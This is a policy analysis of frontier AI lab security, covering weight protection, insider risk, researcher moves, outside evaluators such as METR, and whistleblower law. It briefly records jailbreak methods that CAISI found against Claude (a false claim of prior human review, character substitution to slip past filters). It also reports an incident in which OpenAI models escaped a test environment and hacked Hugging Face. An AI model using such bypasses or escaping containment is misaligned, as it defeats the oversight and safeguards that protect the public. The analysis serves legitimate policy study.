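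The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude on their own cloud services, could have such teams. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, logging and protection against insiders. These controls help, but the partners still operate the machines. If Anthropic counts the cloud companies' privileged staff as sophisticated insiders, the policy's exclusion of such insiders applies to many people outside Anthropic, which few readers of the policy would guess.

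### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside estimates

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up an existing clampdown on internal access after DeepSeek released a competitive model in January. OpenAI limited who could know about sensitive algorithms and new products, a practice it called tenting. While it was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI also moved some proprietary technology onto offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on parts of its offices, and blocked internet connections unless they were explicitly approved.

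Blocking connections by default limits where data can go, which complements a cap on transfer speed. A thief then has to send the weights to an approved destination and stay under the cap. The tents are a form of compartmentalization, so they also protect methods, but colleagues outside a tent cannot point out mistakes in a project they have never heard of.

Google DeepMind ties its security goals to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind makes some of these goals depend on what other developers do. There is a case for this with weights, because protecting one company's model achieves less if a thief can get an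 equally dangerous one elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how well any of these companies meet their own standards. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs had nearly finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on level 4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the labs do not state their levels publicly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in July 2025, but those grades cover safety practices in general, so a company with poorly guarded weights could still score well.

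Anthropic pays outsiders to test its defences and says that auditors identified important improvements to its original ASL-3 design. It has published a summary of its controls but not the audits. In May 2025, about 5.2 percent of its staff worked in security or related roles, just within the 5 to 10 percent it anticipated in its standard.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Part of Anthropic's security had an unplanned test in October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into the company's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, describes Cathedral's founders as former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office.

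The intruders reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said that the intruders did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

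This is the outcome one would hope for from a company that separates its weights from its office software, but it is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Cathedral reported its findings and lost its access, so nobody learned how far a hostile group with more time would have got, and the egress limit may never have been tested.

The leaked data would also help someone recruit an insider. Salaries and job offers show who might be open to a bribe or a better offer, and chat messages can show who works on what and who is unhappy. A spy agency could then approach the few employees who can request access to the weights, whom the ASL-3 standard leaves out. Separating the weights from the personnel files protects them less against a hacker who uses those files to bribe an employee than against one who tries to steal the weights directly.

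### Leaving staff free to move, at some cost in speed

None of the ten controls on Anthropic's February list restricts where an employee can work next. They lower the chance that a departing researcher takes the weights (p in the simple account of a move) without reducing the good the researcher can do elsewhere. An engineer whose access expires after each task has little left to revoke on the last day. A company can therefore get most of the protection it needs for weights without a non-compete clause, provided that the controls also work on the people with the most access. Anthropic's standard is weakest on this condition, but the remedy is better access control, because barring people from leaving doesn't stop them from copying files.

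Controls on copying weights slow work down. As a hypothetical example, if each access request takes 15 minutes of the requester's time and 5 of the approver's, 200 requests a week take about 67 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Most requests would also delay other work. Anthropic tries to limit such delays. For instance, it requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code but uses Claude to help check the routine ones. It said in 2025 that its new rules did not significantly slow its engineers.

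Stronger measures are more burdensome. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering several, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs, a system in which even researchers would reach models only through an interface, and extra protection for its most valuable algorithms. In April it chose two other projects, a way to verify which model had produced an output and a small prototype of its work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic planned the prototype partly to find out how much productivity it would lose.

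In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had run real workloads in prototype environments and planned to move some inference (running finished models) into isolated systems soon. It has not given a figure for the lost productivity. Inference is probably the easiest place to start because it repeats the same operations, whereas researchers constantly need new code, new data and access to each other's experiments.

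## Safety researchers who moved to other labs and to government institutes

Anthropic's controls on copying leave its staff free to change jobs. The value of that freedom depends partly on B, the good people do in their next job. Much of the evidence on B comes from people who left OpenAI.

### Departures from OpenAI

A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research; Tom Brown, the first author of its GPT-3 paper; and Jack Clark, its policy director.

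Researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic may have brought with them the practice of limiting early access to a model. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners, while Clark warned that people might soon use such models for disinformation. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a selected group, including companies looking for security flaws in their own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the Mythos release as a consolidation of the older approach. But OpenAI had explained its staged release publicly, so any company could have copied it without hiring Clark.

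The founders also knew a great deal about building strong models. Several had worked on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing grow. OpenAI had published that work in 2020, but the founders had practical experience of using it, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. In the simple account of a move, B and M were both large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of this, arguing that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A rule against founding or joining a competitor would have prevented both the good and the harm, and it is hard to say which was larger.

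More safety leaders left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May and joined Anthropic about two weeks later. His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, founded a startup, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in August to work on alignment, but left after about six months for another startup, Thinking Machines Lab.

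One line of research can be followed through these moves. In December 2023 a team that included Leike and Collin Burns published experiments testing whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model well, a problem called weak-to-strong generalization. The weak supervisor stands in for humans, and the stronger model for a future AI that outperforms them. The team had a model of roughly GPT-2's ability label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and with an adjustment that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

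OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic and said his new team would work on the same problem. Collin Burns, the first author of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", also moved to Anthropic. Anthropic could have read the paper without hiring either of them, but by hiring them it gained people who knew which experiments had failed and wanted to continue the research. A one-year non-compete would probably have delayed that research, since OpenAI no longer had a team for Leike to return to.

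Most of these moves took safety researchers to a company already known for safety. They concentrate expertise as much as they spread it, and a lab that loses its safety leaders may become less careful.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are a better test of circulation because companies published them on known dates. A framework lists the levels of dangerous ability that a company will test for, called capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It also lists the safeguards the company must have in place before a model reaches each threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back or stop training it.

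| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request, days before its Bletchley Park summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by the next summit |
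| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI a draft, around the time of the Paris summit |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law requiring large frontier developers to publish frameworks |

Publication is a simpler explanation than researcher movement for how the practice spread from company to company, because OpenAI's staff could read Anthropic's policy on the day it appeared. If researchers had carried the practice, some would probably have left Anthropic for OpenAI and Google DeepMind shortly before those companies published their frameworks, but the best-known safety researchers who changed companies moved in the other direction. Leike joined Anthropic only after both rival frameworks were out. Aleksander Madry, who led the OpenAI team responsible for its framework, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Less prominent people may have moved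 unnoticed.

The early frameworks also look like adaptations of a shared idea. All three tied testing to growth in effective computing. OpenAI's called for a test at every twofold increase, Anthropic's called for one at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's aimed for one at every sixfold increase. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, that means a test about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month testing intervals to catch improvements made after the main training run.

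Government pressure best explains why the later companies adopted safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of one another, close to the deadline set in Seoul. California law has since required the largest developers to publish one, regardless of whom they hire.

Researchers' moves did matter to the frameworks at the start. Anthropic's 2023 policy credited ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluation group, with originating the broader approach. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led the group, which was then part of an organisation founded by another former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano. The group later became METR, which now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. A May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, led by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind, had authors from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Christiano's organisation. A ban on moves between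 labs would therefore have done little to slow the frameworks, but a ban on leaving to set up an outside evaluator might have slowed them.

Amodei describes another mechanism, in which the possibility of a move is enough to influence a lab. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them attracted by some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. A candidate who has never worked at Anthropic has none of its secrets to take to a rival, so this influence adds nothing to M, but it depends on people being free to choose between labs. The evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with an interest in the story, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

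Publishing a framework is also easier than applying one well. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. Experienced evaluators can spot such mistakes. Hiring them may therefore improve how a company applies its framework, even if it could have copied the text for free, though the publication dates cannot show whether it does.

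### What former lab staff bring to government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, hired several people from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and co-wrote the Shevlane paper. In 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US counterpart, which the US government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

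Researchers who have trained models at a lab know to ask for a version with fewer safeguards when they later test models elsewhere. They know such versions exist because a model passes through that stage before its safety training. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which can hide what it is able to do. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. With its safeguards on, the model refuses 90 and answers eight of the other ten correctly. If a version with fewer safeguards answers 80 of the 100 correctly, the tester learns how much the safeguards were hiding and what a thief could get by removing them.

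SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that developers sometimes give models with reduced safeguards to CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had agreed to testing in 2024, had recently renegotiated their terms.

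In tests with Anthropic, CAISI found that users could get past safeguards by claiming that a human reviewer had already checked the request, or by substituting characters to disguise forbidden words from a filter. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. An outside hacker might have found them too, but probably would not have reported them. The public record doesn't separate what former lab staff contributed from what the access made possible, so the 40 assessments are much better evidence that access helps than that hiring them does.

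CAISI's agreements with labs are voluntary, and the center has no permanent legal standing, so its access may depend on whether labs trust it. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand access by law but meets reluctance from labs because it is a regulator. A tester whom lab staff already know may get better cooperation, but that familiarity could also make the tester less critical.

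Burns's next job is the clearest recent example of a move into government, though it failed almost at once. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, and he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity. According to SecureWorld, he was out after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding.

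Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. The director of CAISI's parent agency was filling in by August, when Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI's staff answered to the White House, and the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former lab staff who join an institute can do little for the public if it cannot keep a director or publish its findings.

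Burns's case also suggests that selling shares, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, may not be enough. It removes the financial stake, but officials may still distrust someone because of a former employer. If a researcher can give up equity and then hold the job for only four days, the next one with valuable shares will be harder to recruit.

### The reserve of outside talent

A government can also use outside experts without asking them to leave their jobs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government who would help with AI and national security as needed. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, leads the effort with the defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)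 describes the members as top experts. A separate clause of the memorandum offers companies help with vetting their own staff.

Within 120 days, by 3 October, the agencies had only to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve. The memorandum sets no size, budget or terms of service, and all its orders are subject to available funding. It also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to bring technical staff into government jobs, which could help testers more directly than the reserve if CAISI benefits.

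A reserve could work well for short tasks. A lab researcher might spend two weeks helping an agency design a test or investigate an incident, then return to the lab. The researcher would not have to give up a career, and the government would get more current knowledge than from someone who left a lab years ago.

The drawback is that a reservist who helps the government examine a rival's unreleased model might return to their employer with useful knowledge of it. Existing law lets some outside experts serve as temporary federal employees for up to 130 days a year, subject to conflict-of-interest rules, but the memorandum does not specify whether reservists would serve that way. A sensible rule would bar them from examining models made by their employer or its competitors, which would leave them plenty of work on test design and foreign models.

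### Conflicts of interest, departures and leaks

Staff also move from public bodies to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, secured the original testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced those agreements, but any official who tests companies and might later work for one faces a possible conflict of interest. A waiting period would reduce that conflict but would make the government job less attractive.

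The drain may be smaller for government AI jobs in general. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. But these officers managed the use of AI, and labs probably compete much harder for the few specialists who can test a frontier model. Losing even two or three of those specialists would be noticeable at a tiny institute.

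Secrets can also leak from outsiders who are given access to unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet, and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

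The March theft would have been more serious if the key had opened an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The thief could have asked the model for dangerous help until somebody cancelled the key. But the thief would not have had the weights, so the access could have ended within minutes of discovery. F, the harm from stolen files, is therefore much smaller for testers who use a model remotely than for employees who can reach the weight file. A stronger restriction would keep the least guarded models on company premises and have testers visit.

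People inside the testing bodies present a different risk because they learn about several companies. Six evaluators would add only 0.15 percent to the number of insiders at a company of 4,000 people, but their access may be unusually broad. An evaluator may need to compare evidence from many teams, while an employee in one compartment might know a training recipe or the results of a single test.

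### Outside evaluators and METR's assessment

A company can inform outsiders without anyone changing jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its rivals did.

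Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the main terms, under which Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

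These terms are better than the earlier ones. METR published another review that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole document. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions and the team did not change its conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint.

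The first large product of the deeper access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

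METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. One important measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

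Internal access mattered to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

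Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the terms of this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October, possibly because the work had started two months before that announcement.

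Redaction can separate the safety benefit of research from its methods, whereas a researcher who joins a rival brings both. METR's published conclusions gave the public some of the safety benefit, while the redactions kept the methods from competitors. However, the company under assessment decides what to redact, and readers cannot check the most important evidence. Mowshowitz argues that Congress should ask to see the full report.

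Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to write rules for. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them often trained, worked or lived alongside the people who build them.

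Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot dismiss their supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement if the findings became inconvenient. Amodei's November proposals partly address this by making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. A law would also have to define adequate access, and RUSI says companies, evaluators and governments have not yet agreed on a definition.

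Embedded evaluators can also carry secrets away in memory. METR works with several AI companies, the UK institute and the European AI Office, so its staff may learn secrets from more than one competitor. If an employee later joins a lab, the other companies will depend mainly on a confidentiality agreement, as they do when their own researchers leave.

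## Employees who warned the public and regulators

A former evaluator's confidentiality agreement covers only secrets, and most companies ask their own staff to sign something similar. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to agree to much more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit paperwork contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. It also forbade signers to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years of work. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, risked losing vested equity.

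Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat to do so and released former staff from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

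OpenAI's non-disparagement clause had also bound people whose job was to judge AI companies from outside. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former staff who might have signed, includes an editor's note that Beth Barnes of METR had only recently been released from the agreement. One former employee who signed wrote that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but finding out could have meant risking most of one's savings.

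A non-disparagement clause does almost nothing for security. OpenAI's staff had already promised to keep its secrets, and that promise still bound them after the clause was removed. In the simple account of a move, the clause left p, F and M unchanged and lowered B, because it stopped people from sharing criticism that contained no secrets.

In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements also made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before talking to regulators. The commission's rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to it.

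### The request for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

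1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not use vested equity to punish it.
2. Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, provided that people protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", in words that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted.

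The fourth principle is the contentious one because it would excuse a leak. The letter limited it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. It did not specify who decides whether a process has failed, and employees and companies will often disagree about that.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is fair, but one would expect few details from people who believed that sharing them could make them lose their equity or get them sued. Kokotajlo described one problem to Fortune (2024), a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very capable AI.

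### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, is a harder case because he had criticised the company's security and it accused him of leaking.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that held and trained the models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the police. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on insider-threat hiring, it made that choice because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives did not think a foreign government was involved. Aschenbrenner later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024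 for leaking.

In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comments, after checking it for sensitive material. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason for firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his departure, that it disagreed with his account of its security, and that it had dealt with the forum hack and informed the board before he joined.

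Both accounts could be partly true. Nobody seems to dispute that he sent a document outside the company, and a company may well treat its expected timeline as a secret. But researchers often ask outsiders for comments, and an employer can punish a critic for breaking a rule that it doesn't enforce against anyone else. OpenAI has not published how it treated other people who shared similar documents, which one would need to know to judge whether it singled him out.

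The two disclosures in the case also differed. The memo went to the board, which is entitled to know everything about the company, so sending it could not be a leak. The document went to people with no duty to act on it. Even by his own account, he shared it to get feedback, not to report wrongdoing, so whistleblower law would not have covered it.

### What the law counts as a report

US law distinguishes a report from a leak mainly by who receives the information and why. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also protects disclosures in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in contracts about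 confidential information. An employer that does not can still sue, but it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it did not notify.

The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it has several gaps:

- **Recipients.** It does not cover telling journalists, as former staff did when they described OpenAI's security lapses to Reuters. On a plain reading it also leaves out METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.
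- **Jobs.** It blocks a trade secret lawsuit but does not stop an employer from firing the person.
- **Gathering evidence.** It does not excuse breaking into a system. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum continue its suit against an employee who had carried out documents and given them to his lawyer, because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions.
- **Legal dangers.** A researcher may find that a model could help someone make a pathogen and that the company plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, there is no violation to report.

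Sayidali and colleagues point out that the people behind the 2024 letter faced this last problem. The risks they feared were not illegal yet.

Newer measures fill some of these gaps.

| Measure | Who | Which concerns | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | US officials or a lawyer | In force since 2016 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
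| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office or national authorities, sometimes the public | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection set to apply from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | Security lapses, violations, serious dangers | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

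SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, also bars developers of frontier models from punishing covered staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about reports at least quarterly.

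The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they probably don't cover an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

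SB 53 also makes the older federal immunity more useful. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking state law. Anyone at the company, including the engineer, should then be able to report this confidentially to a state official without liability under trade secret law, though the engineer could still lose the job.

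**The EU's channel** is an encrypted online tool that lets people anonymously report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions. Protection against retaliation comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which works through the national laws of member states. The directive allows people to go public if they have reported a breach and nobody has acted in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. This is fairly close to what the 2024 letter wanted. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool but, if fired for reporting, probably cannot rely on a European court to get the job back.

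The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fit this report's subject best. It covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and it protects reports made inside the company. Aschenbrenner's memo would have closely fit these terms, but the Act would not have excused sending the other document to outsiders. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the current proposals. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

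None of these laws makes retaliation easy to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. SB 53 helps somewhat because once a covered employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

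### Warnings that gave away no secrets

A person can warn the public about AI without revealing anything confidential. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which they asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. About a third of them, 394, worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

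That is more than eighty times the number who signed in 2024. Some of the growth probably reflects the lower risk to signers, since the 2026 letter made a request of the government, while the 2024 letter criticised their employers. Still, the 2026 letter showed officials how many people building the technology wanted a means of slowing it down, which they could not easily have learned elsewhere. The signers did not have to change jobs or open confidential files to provide this information.

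Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful to control. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the main stage of training a model. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. In October, the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify.

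Pre-training researchers pose about as large a risk as anyone to the secrecy of a company's methods, because they work on those methods directly. But Coxon could explain why he feared losing control of AI without revealing how either company trains its models. His knowledge made his warning credible even though he did not have to disclose it. A non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's might have kept him quiet, but a non-compete clause would have made no difference.

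### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside.

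OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

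The researchers describe three separate reasons:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
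- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still spot bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He says senior staff knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

They also deny being the source for a September article in The Information about a less monitorable technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their work.

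Later reporting slightly helps the company's case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* relays a Wall Street Journal report that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal, an encrypted messaging app, unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution against hackers, but they also mean that neither side can now show what the researchers sent.

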